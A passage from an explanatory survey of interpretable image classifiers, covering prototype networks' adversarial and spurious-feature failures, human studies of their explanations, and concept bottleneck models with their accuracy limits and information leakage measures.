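A box in the right place can still mislead if the network matches its contents on an unexpected property. Chen and colleagues reported that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) proposed that ProtoPNet should score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. It then showed that ProtoPNet can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

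Adding noise too faint for a person to notice made ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with an even higher similarity score. The network still named the right species, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the mismatch.

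Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs, counting it as a success if it moved at least one of the five strongest matches to a different place. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Ordinary image networks are also vulnerable to this kind of noise, and ProtoPNet's prototypes inherit the weakness from its encoder.

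The standard defense is adversarial training, which means training the network on images that contain such noise. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. These losses of about 20 points are far larger than the loss from using prototypes.

The opposite failure can happen without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint blocks and smears. A network with a ResNet-34 encoder learned to use the compression as evidence of species. Its accuracy was 82.1% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern but 46.1% on the original test photographs, which people can barely tell apart from the compressed versions.

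None of this appeared in the explanations, which still showed one piece of a bird beside another. Like the "sports" variable that also encoded gender, the prototypes carried information that their labels, in this case pictures, did not show. A similar fault could easily arise in medicine if, for instance, a hospital scanned most of its sick patients on one machine and most of its healthy patients on another.

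Compressing half of the training photographs at random, regardless of species, mostly removed the problem. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 77.7% with ResNet-34, about two points below that of a ProtoPNet trained without compressed images. The other two encoders lost almost no accuracy. This repair is simple, but engineers can only apply it to a false clue they already suspect.

### Which property drives a match

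Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to look for such clues by altering one visual property of a photograph at a time: hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. For example, they changed shape by bending the picture along a wave, and texture by smoothing away fine detail. They adjusted the five changes so that each moved the encoder's features by the same average amount. A property's importance for a match between a prototype and a patch is $g - \hat g$, where $g$ is their similarity before the change and $\hat g$ is their similarity after it. Averaging this difference over the training photographs, with more weight on those that match the prototype well, gives the property's importance for the prototype as a whole.

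They applied this to all 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet. Saturation and contrast usually mattered only moderately, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Many results matched what a person would guess, but some did not. One prototype showed a pair of webbed red feet, but its matches depended on the color and hardly at all on the webbing. Another seemed to show a red eye but also matched birds with black eyes, because the network was responding to the light and dark stripes around the eye. In both cases the box was on a sensible part of the bird, but a reader would still have misunderstood the match.

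A prototype's overall profile can be misleading too. Nauta and colleagues found a prototype that depended mainly on shape on average but matched some photographs because of their hue, texture or contrast. Their method leaves the classifier unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy, but the network has to process five altered copies of every photograph. The method also tests only the properties chosen in advance, and these overlap, since smoothing away texture can blur a shape. Nobody knows the true reason for a match, so the results can't be checked against it.

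### Does a prototype stay on one body part?

The CUB photographs come with the locations of 15 body parts, which allow a cruder but more objective test. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around each prototype's strongest match in every test photograph of its species, and recorded which parts fell inside. A model's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes for which the same part appears in at least 80% of the boxes. Its stability score is the percentage of matches whose box still contains exactly the same parts after they add random noise to the photograph.

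Across five encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 and its stability from 53.8 to 60.4. So more than two-thirds of its prototypes did not consistently match any one part, which is hard to reconcile with the examples Chen and colleagues chose. ProtoTree did worse on both measures, with consistency between 10.0 and 21.5 and stability below 30.

Huang and colleagues then built an improved ProtoPNet. Early layers of an encoder preserve information about location better than late ones, so the researchers trained the late layers to match the early layers' pattern of similarities between positions. They also made each species' score depend only on that species' prototypes. With a ResNet-34 encoder, consistency rose from 15.1 to 70.6, stability from 53.8 to 72.1 and accuracy from 79.2% to 84.0%.

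Most of the gain in consistency came from other changes. Before adding either component, Huang and colleagues changed the similarity measure and training settings and penalized duplicate prototypes. These changes alone raised consistency to 52.9 and accuracy to 82.3%. The black box in their comparison also scored 82.3%, but that figure matches the one Chen and colleagues had published years earlier, and nobody had tuned that black box in the same way. The result shows that prototypes can be made more consistent without reducing ProtoPNet's accuracy, but not that they make it more accurate than a black box.

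Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate prototype models tend to be more consistent, and concluded that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. That pattern has exceptions, such as the loss of overlap with object parts in the *DisParQ* experiments.

Both scores depend on the enlarged similarity map, so errors in the map affect them. A low score may mean that the prototype matches different parts in different images, or that the map puts the box in the wrong place. A high score doesn't show why the prototype matched, because a prototype that always lands on the head could still be responding to compression artifacts there.

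### What people do with the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether prototype explanations help the people who read them. It ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants had heard of machine learning or knew the basics. The bird photographs used in the studies were meant to be hard for non-experts. The studies compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with BagNet and with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that were important to a black-box model's prediction.

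In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. With ProtoPNet, participants believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. They believed more of the wrong predictions with the other methods: 57.6% with BagNet, 62.8% with ProtoTree and 67.2% with GradCAM.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one without knowing the names, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, participants chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, 45.6% with BagNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, a post-hoc method. GradCAM's advantage disappeared on misclassified photographs, where participants succeeded only 26.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues did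 not run that harder version with prototypes because the explanations were too complex. Even the shorter ProtoPNet study took participants about twice as long as the GradCAM one.

Participants also rated how similar each boxed region was to its prototype. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), and their correlation with ProtoPNet's scores was negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants probably understood the reasoning but disagreed with the models about what looks alike. They gave higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of the species they chose, which is how ProtoPNet is supposed to work, and they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

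*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), a later study of how people judge prototypes, criticizes these tests for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which it argues produces unreliable answers. It also points out that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by species and hid the similarity values, whereas the classifiers compare prototypes across species and use those values to decide.

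The objection is partly fair, since participants never saw the full scoring sheet that Chen and colleagues designed. But if they had seen the numbers, they could have found the model's answer by picking the largest total, without looking at the birds. Hiding the numbers tested whether the pictures themselves explain anything. ProtoTree's low correlation is also hard to attribute to the rating scale, which had only four steps.

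Participants still wanted explanations, even though the explanations had led them to accept about half of the model's errors. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. Averaged over all the methods, participants required 6.2 points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. Prototype classifiers typically lose only one to three points, so most of these participants would probably accept that loss.

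## How does a concept bottleneck work, and what accuracy does it cost?

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image networks that first estimate named properties, or concepts, such as wing color or the presence of a bone spur, and then predict the label from those estimates alone. The explanation is easier to read than a prototype classifier's, which shows two pictures without naming what they have in common, but someone has to choose the concepts and label the training images with them.

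### Two stages and two losses

The concept predictor $g$ takes an image $x$ and returns $k$ numbers, $\hat c = g(x)$, one for each concept. The label predictor $f$ takes only those numbers and returns the answer, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. To classify bird species, Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum as the label predictor, so a person can see how much each concept adds to each species' score. The concept predictor is a large image network that nobody can interpret.

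Every training image needs a label $y$ and a value $c_j$ for each concept. The concept loss $L_{C_j}$ measures how far the estimate of concept $j$ is from its labeled value, and the task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the final answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with these losses:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept values. In use, the label predictor receives estimates instead, which it never met in training.
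- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the label predictor to its estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing, over all training images,

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

A large weight $\lambda$ on the concepts keeps their estimates close to the labels. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. At intermediate values, joint training can shift a concept's estimate away from its label if the shift helps predict the answer.

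### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design by naming the bird species in CUB photographs from 112 yes-or-no attributes, and by grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The table gives the percentage of birds misclassified and the root mean square error for knees, which is a typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

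| Model | Birds, error (%) | Knees, error (grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5 | 0.441 |
| Standard network, also trained to predict concepts | 16.2 | 0.425 |

The bottleneck was 2.4 to 6.8 points less accurate than the standard network on birds and slightly more accurate on knees. The network in the last row is a fairer baseline because it learned from the same concept labels but did not have to base its answer only on those concepts. The best bottleneck was 3.7 points less accurate than that network on birds, and its advantage on knees is within the variation between training runs.

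Knee X-rays suit a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. The concept labels may also have made the task easier, since they partly reflect whether a radiologist had already found the disease. Radiologists had recorded most of the features only for patients who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study, and Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero.

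The bird labels have a similar weakness. Individual annotations were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label for each attribute. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network can match such labels by recognizing the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without using the wings in the photograph.

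When trained on about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model performed as well as the standard network did with all of them. This fits the argument of Dziugaite and colleagues that restricting a model helps most when data are scarce. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

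### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who disagrees with one of the estimates can change it and see how the answer changes. To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced estimates with the values in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became much more accurate, but only after corrections to several groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colors. These results are optimistic, since the simulated expert never makes a mistake and the dataset gives every bird of a species the same attributes.

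The models that were most accurate without corrections did not benefit most from them. Independent training gave the lowest error once every knee feature had its true value, because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its estimates with true values, because its label predictor had learned to use numbers that no longer measured the named concepts.

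In the joint bird model, the right value for a corrected concept was not obvious because the label predictor used unbounded scores instead of probabilities. Koh and colleagues entered a typically high score for "present" and a typically low one for "absent". Corrections helped more in a version that used probabilities, but that version's error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

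Corrections can also fail when the concepts are poorly chosen. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on a synthetic robot-classification task in which the true concepts are known. Correcting uncertain concepts usually raised accuracy but could lower it when the concept set was generated automatically.

### The best accuracy that true concepts allow

Suppose that only true yes-or-no concept values reach the label predictor. Two images with the same pattern of values then receive the same answer, however different they look. For each pattern $c$, the best strategy is to name the most common label among images with that pattern, which is correct with probability $\max_y P(y \mid c)$. Averaging over the patterns gives the highest accuracy that any label predictor can achieve:

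$$A^\star = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c).$$

Take four equally likely species and a single concept, "red beak", which is true of species A and B and false of C and D. Half of the photographs show a red beak, and naming A for all of them is correct half of the time. The same holds for C and D among the others, so

$$A^\star = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 50\%.$$

More data or a larger network cannot raise this ceiling, even if an unrestricted network could identify all four species perfectly. A second concept that is true of A and C would give each species its own pattern and raise the ceiling to 100%.

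More generally, $k$ yes-or-no concepts allow at most $2^k$ patterns, and the model can predict only one label for each pattern. With $N$ equally likely labels, accuracy is therefore at most $2^k/N$. Seven concepts could distinguish at most 128 of CUB's 200 species, which limits accuracy to 64%. Eight might be enough, but only if they gave every species a different pattern.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, states that avoiding this loss requires the concepts to capture all the information the image holds about the label. It concludes that a concept set missing something the task requires must reduce performance compared with an unrestricted model. Strictly, it reduces the best achievable performance, not necessarily that of a model trained on limited data.

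The loss of accuracy on birds probably comes mostly from mistakes in estimating the attributes, not from missing concepts. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same values for 112 attributes, so the true values would identify every species unless two species shared the same set. The sequential model was wrong about only 3.4% of the attributes, but that is nearly four per photograph.

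The formula also assumes that the concept layer passes on only whether each concept is true, but most concept layers pass on a graded score. A network could give "red beak" a score of 0.9 for species A and 0.7 for species B. The label predictor could then separate the two species although both have red beaks, and accuracy could exceed 50%. This is called leakage, and accuracy above the ceiling is a sign that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

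### Concepts without hand labels

The original design needed hand-labeled concepts, which restricted it to datasets that people had already annotated in detail. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method that obtains both the concepts and their labels from general-purpose models.

1. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to a class name, since the concept "lemon" would not explain a prediction of "lemon".
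2. They ran every training image through an existing encoder, and also through CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a phrase fits an image.
3. They trained a concept layer on the encoder's features so that each concept's variable rises and falls with CLIP's score for that phrase, and dropped the concepts that still matched poorly.
4. They fitted a weighted sum that predicts the class from the concepts, with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

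The label-free concept bottleneck model was the first concept bottleneck to work at the scale of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the unmodified encoder, a ResNet-50. Part of the loss comes from making the final layer sparse, so that each class depends on only a few concepts. The same encoder with an equally sparse final layer and no concepts reached 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for about 1.8 points of the loss and the concepts for the other 2.4. On four other datasets, including CUB, the loss ranged from 2.4 to 5.0 points.

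Removing the human labelers also removes a check on what the concepts mean. The training target for "red beak" is now a score from CLIP, which is a black box. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) found that the concepts for classifying images even included "loud music".

### Random words as concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested whether such concepts need to mean anything. They made phrases from one to five random English words, used CLIP to score each bird photograph against each phrase, and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores. With 512 concepts, the random phrases were as accurate as descriptions written by GPT-3. Using 256 made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy of the random phrases dropped sharply.

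Simple algebra shows how a classifier can predict correctly from meaningless concepts. Suppose an encoder describes each image by two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the species depends only on $z_1$. Let two arbitrary concepts have the scores $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Then $z_1 = (c_1 + c_2)/2$, so a weighted sum of the concept scores recovers $z_1$ exactly, whatever the concepts are named.

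Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Take an encoder with $d$ features and a linear classifier with weights $w$ on those features. Replace the features with $k$ random combinations of them, as in a concept layer that nobody has trained, and let $E$ be the average squared error of the best imitation of the classifier. Then

$$E \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{if } k<d, \qquad E = 0 \quad\text{if } k\ge d,$$

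where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, fewer than half as many as the 4,505 concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues placed on top of it. Without a limit on the final weights, a layer of random numbers that large would cost no accuracy at all.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compared models that use an average of only five concepts per class. On ImageNet, an untrained concept layer scored 19 points below the label-free model. On CUB, however, it scored 68.9%, compared with 53.5% for the label-free model. The encoder used for CUB had already learned to separate the bird species, so even arbitrary mixtures of its features were good evidence of the species.

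Training a larger model and then showing only its five strongest concepts does not solve the problem. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed. An explanation listing only those five concepts would have left out others that decided those predictions.

VLG-CBM, a concept bottleneck model, appeared to combine short explanations with high accuracy. Its concept labels come from an object detector that searches images for whatever a phrase describes. On ImageNet it reached 73.15% accuracy with five concepts per class, three percentage points below the unmodified encoder. But the detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes for which a language model suggested that concept.

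A short list of concepts is not enough to show that their names are correct. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this on CUB by replacing the concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the black box's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. If the training labels can mark "bird pizza" as present only in photographs of one species, learning to detect it is nearly the same as learning to detect that species. When De Santis and colleagues searched every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts.

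### Concepts taken from the network itself

Concept lists written in advance may omit what a task requires or include things that no image shows. De Santis and colleagues instead looked for concepts in a black-box model that had already learned the task. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's features as variables, only a few of which are active for any image, hoping that each variable would respond to one recognizable pattern. The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 then named each variable based on the images that activated it most, and labeled about 1,000 images per concept for whether they showed the named property.

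They trained a new concept layer on those labels instead of reusing the autoencoder's variables, because a name is only a guess about what a variable encodes. To keep explanations short, they limited the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of a class's total concept contributions. With a limit of five, their model, M-CBM, reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 73.7% on CUB and 72.8% on skin lesions. The corresponding black-box models reached 76.2%, 76.7% and 79.4%, about 4, 3 and 7 points higher.

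The next table compares ImageNet results for the same type of encoder under Srivastava and colleagues' stricter limit, an average of five nonzero weights per class.

| Concept layer | Source of the concept labels | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified ResNet-50) | None | 76.1 |
| VLG-CBM | Object detector, only in images of chosen classes | 73.2 |
| M-CBM | GPT-4.1, in images of all classes | 71.2 |
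| Label-free | CLIP | 60.3 |
| Untrained | None | 41.5 |

M-CBM's accuracy loss on ImageNet and CUB falls to about 2.5 points when averaged over limits from five to 30 concepts. But at least on CUB, the problem that Yan and colleagues found returns when explanations are longer. De Santis and colleagues repeated their procedure with random words. The real concepts did clearly better than the random words with three to five concepts per decision, but only about as well with ten or more. The accuracy regained by allowing more concepts may therefore come from information that the concepts' names do not describe.

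Label quality is another weak point. GPT-4.1's labels matched CUB's own attribute labels, which are noisy, 69% of the time when it received 25 images at once and 74% when it received them one at a time. Labeling ImageNet in batches cost about $370, while doing it one image at a time would have cost about $9,250. When De Santis and colleagues used an open model instead of GPT-4.1, ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%, partly because the open model's concept names were more generic and fewer distinct ones remained.

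In an article published by Engineers Ireland, De Santis says that black-box models still outperform his. Knab and colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as persistent. They add that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favors models with large concept sets and hides part of the trade-off. More than 80% of the works they surveyed deal only with images, so there is much less evidence about the trade-off for other kinds of data.

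The accuracy gap can nearly disappear on smaller tasks. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a bottleneck that matches its black-box teacher on most of six datasets, exceeds it on flowers and comes within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions. On Imagenette, which contains ten ImageNet classes, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the bottleneck's full accuracy. But four well-chosen yes-or-no concepts could in principle separate ten classes, so 27 graded scores could carry a lot of information that the concept names don't describe.

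## What leaks through a concept bottleneck, and how is it measured?

Graded concept values can leak information beyond the yes or no that a person reads from them. Researchers can measure this extra information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Take again the four equally likely species A, B, C and D, of which only A and B have a red beak. Identifying the species takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The true value of "red beak" rules out half of the candidates, so it supplies 1 bit. Now suppose that a network gives "red beak" the value 0.95 for species A, 0.55 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.05 for D. With a threshold of 0.5, all four readings are correct, but each species also has its own value. If $c$ is the true concept, $\hat c$ the network's value for it, $y$ the species, and $I$ the information that one quantity gives about another, then

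$$I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

has leaked.

A linear label predictor can use that extra bit. It gives each species the score $2vx - v^2$, where $x$ is the concept value for a new photograph and $v$ is the usual value for that species. The score is a weight times $x$ plus a constant, and it is highest for the species whose $v$ is closest to $x$. The model classifies all four species correctly, although the true values of the concept allow at most 50% accuracy.

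### Concepts that should predict nothing

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a bottleneck to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every remaining image. A label predictor given the true concept values could only guess and would be right half of the time, but the actual bottleneck reached 69% accuracy.

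This leakage occurred even though the concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even labels were used. A network's confidence that an image shows a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so the value also carries information about digits that are not 4s. In this experiment, the value correlated strongly (−0.72) with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Leakage therefore doesn't require training that rewards it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on artificial data, where graded values of irrelevant concepts gave high accuracy and rounding them to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%.

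Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values, and each concept was which side of a boundary an image fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, here using 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values (%) | Accuracy from graded values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
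| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

The graded values always did better than the yes-or-no values, and with 100 concepts they came within seven points of a network that took the pixels directly as input. The yes-or-no values also reached 78%, so even a binary layer can help prediction when its concepts mean nothing. Yan and colleagues later found the same with random words.

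A third experiment left out a concept that the task needed. Each example had three independent coordinates, and its label was true if at least two of them were positive. The bottleneck had variables for the signs of only two coordinates. When those signs differ, which happens half of the time, the label depends on the third, so predictions based only on the two true signs can be at most 75% accurate. With a small weight on the concept loss, a jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Each of its variables still predicted the sign it was named after almost perfectly, but also predicted the sign of the missing coordinate with a ranking score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

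Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in models trained on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten clinical features. A label predictor given that feature's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the feature. Jointly trained bottlenecks with one feature had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint bottleneck with all ten. The variable named after one feature therefore carried nearly as much useful information as ten variables together.

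Sequential training, which trains the concept network before the label predictor, produced errors much closer to those from the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues argued that this order gives the concept network no incentive to learn about the label. The digit experiment shows that some label information can still leak through.

Leakage can also distort which concepts appear to matter. Margeloiu and colleagues used an attribution method on the bird data to compare each concept's importance in a bottleneck with its importance when the label predictor received true concept values. The importances in the sequential model accounted for 47% of the variation in the true-value importances, and those in the joint model for only 24%. The joint model would therefore often mislead a reader about which attributes distinguish two species.

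### Measuring leakage

Leakage can be invisible in ordinary test scores. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two bottlenecks on artificial pictures of solid shapes. The two differed only in the weight on the concept loss, and both predicted the concepts and the labels perfectly. Replacing all predicted concepts with their true values left one model's accuracy unchanged but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points.

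Parisini and colleagues define two scores to detect this. Concepts-task leakage measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the information needed to identify the label. For the four species, the score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

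Interconcept leakage measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. Let $J(a,b)$ be the information that two variables share, divided by $\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, where $H$ is again the information needed to identify a variable's value. Then

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; J(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - J(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

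Suppose the bottleneck has a second concept, "long tail", which is true of A and C. Knowing whether a bird's beak is red reveals nothing about its tail, but the graded beak value identifies the species and therefore whether its tail is long. If the tail variable is exactly 0 or 1, the score is $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 1} \approx 0.71$.

The scores for concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage were both close to zero for bottlenecks that pass on only yes-or-no values and whose two parts were trained separately. Across eight test settings, the accuracy lost when true concept values replaced the predicted ones had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with concepts-task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, did worse in most settings and gave some leak-free bottlenecks scores as high as those of leaky ones.

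The concepts-task score can still miss leakage because it only subtracts one amount of information from another. Suppose the "red beak" variable recorded the tail instead of the beak. It would supply 1 bit about the species, exactly as much as the true beak value, and its score would be zero. Yet its accuracy at recognizing red beaks would be no better than chance, so the score is only informative alongside concept accuracy.

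Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by asking what the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty left when the predicted concepts are also known. It equals 1 bit for both the original four values and the beak variable that records the tail.

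Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing their average prediction losses. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, and the estimates generally fell as the leakage did. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results. Noise and imperfect classifiers made a few estimates negative, although a real amount of information cannot be. An inadequate classifier could also miss leakage that the bottleneck's own label predictor uses.

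Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by classification performance instead of bits. They sort the $k$ concepts from least to most correlated with the label. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the predicted values. With $F_\ell$ and $\hat F_\ell$ as the two classifiers' scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, their leakage score is equivalent to

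$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \max(\hat F_\ell - F_\ell,\, 0)}{\sum_{\ell} (1 - F_\ell)}.$$

One measure of leakage is how much better the predicted concepts predict the label than the true concepts do, as a share of the largest improvement possible. The order of the concepts matters because the least relevant ones should predict the label poorly, so any success with them suggests leakage.

The table applies all four measures to the species example. It assumes that Debole and colleagues' classifier can separate the four values.

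| Measure | What it compares | Result for the four species |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task leakage | Label information in a predicted concept and in its true value | 0.5 |
| Interconcept leakage | Information shared by two predicted concepts and by their true values | 0.71 (with "long tail" added) |
| Conditional information | Uncertainty about the label with and without the predicted concepts, given the true ones | 1 bit |
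| LEAK | Performance of linear classifiers on predicted and on true concepts | 1 |

The same fault can thus score 0.5 or 1, so figures from different papers cannot be compared directly. All four measures also require true concept values, so people who use a label-free bottleneck because they lack concept labels cannot directly calculate how much it leaks.

Parisini and colleagues used their leakage scores to find out what affects leakage. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage, but never to zero. Unbounded concept scores leaked more than concept probabilities. Removing some of the concepts a task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

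Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the label predictor was a weighted sum but the task required a more complicated rule. If a readable label predictor can't express the true rule, training can move part of that rule into the concept values, where nobody can see it.

### When foundation models supply the concepts

Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as CLIP, which supplied the concept scores for the label-free bottleneck. Debole and colleagues tested whether concepts from these models are as good as concepts with reliable labels. They gave every bottleneck the same list of concepts, so the bottlenecks differed only in their design and the source of their concept values. The tasks were detecting a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes, predicting the recorded gender of celebrities from photographs, and identifying bird species in CUB.

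The machine-made labels varied greatly in quality. On birds, the object detector behind VLG-CBM averaged 97% precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it found). On faces, the best model reached only 69% and 67%, and on the artificial scenes CLIP reached about 30% on both. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial scenes looked too unlike the models' training images.

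LaBo is a concept bottleneck that feeds CLIP's scores directly into a weighted sum, and LLaVA is a language model that can answer questions about images.

| Bottleneck and source of its concepts | Artificial scenes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reference labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Label-free, CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM, object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
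| Standard, answers from LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Some bottlenecks did well at the task but detected their concepts poorly. On the artificial scenes, the label-free bottleneck scored 0.96 at the task, compared with 0.99 for the standard model, which had reference labels. But its variables scored only 0.31 at detecting the properties they were named after, compared with 0.99 for the standard model. On faces, every bottleneck scored at least 0.95 at the task, but none of those with machine-made labels scored above 0.51 on concepts.

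Low leakage scores should be interpreted just as carefully. VLG-CBM scored 0.06 on the artificial scenes, but its predictions there were close to guesses, so it had little useful information to leak.

The scores near zero on birds are harder to interpret. The label-free bottleneck identified species about as well as the standard one (0.68 against 0.69), but its variables scored only 0.25 on the named attributes, so its information about species must have come from something else. Its leakage score is probably low because CUB's attribute labels, if processed in the usual way, are identical for all birds of a species. The true concepts then identify the species so well that the predicted ones can hardly do better, and the measure counts leakage only when they do.

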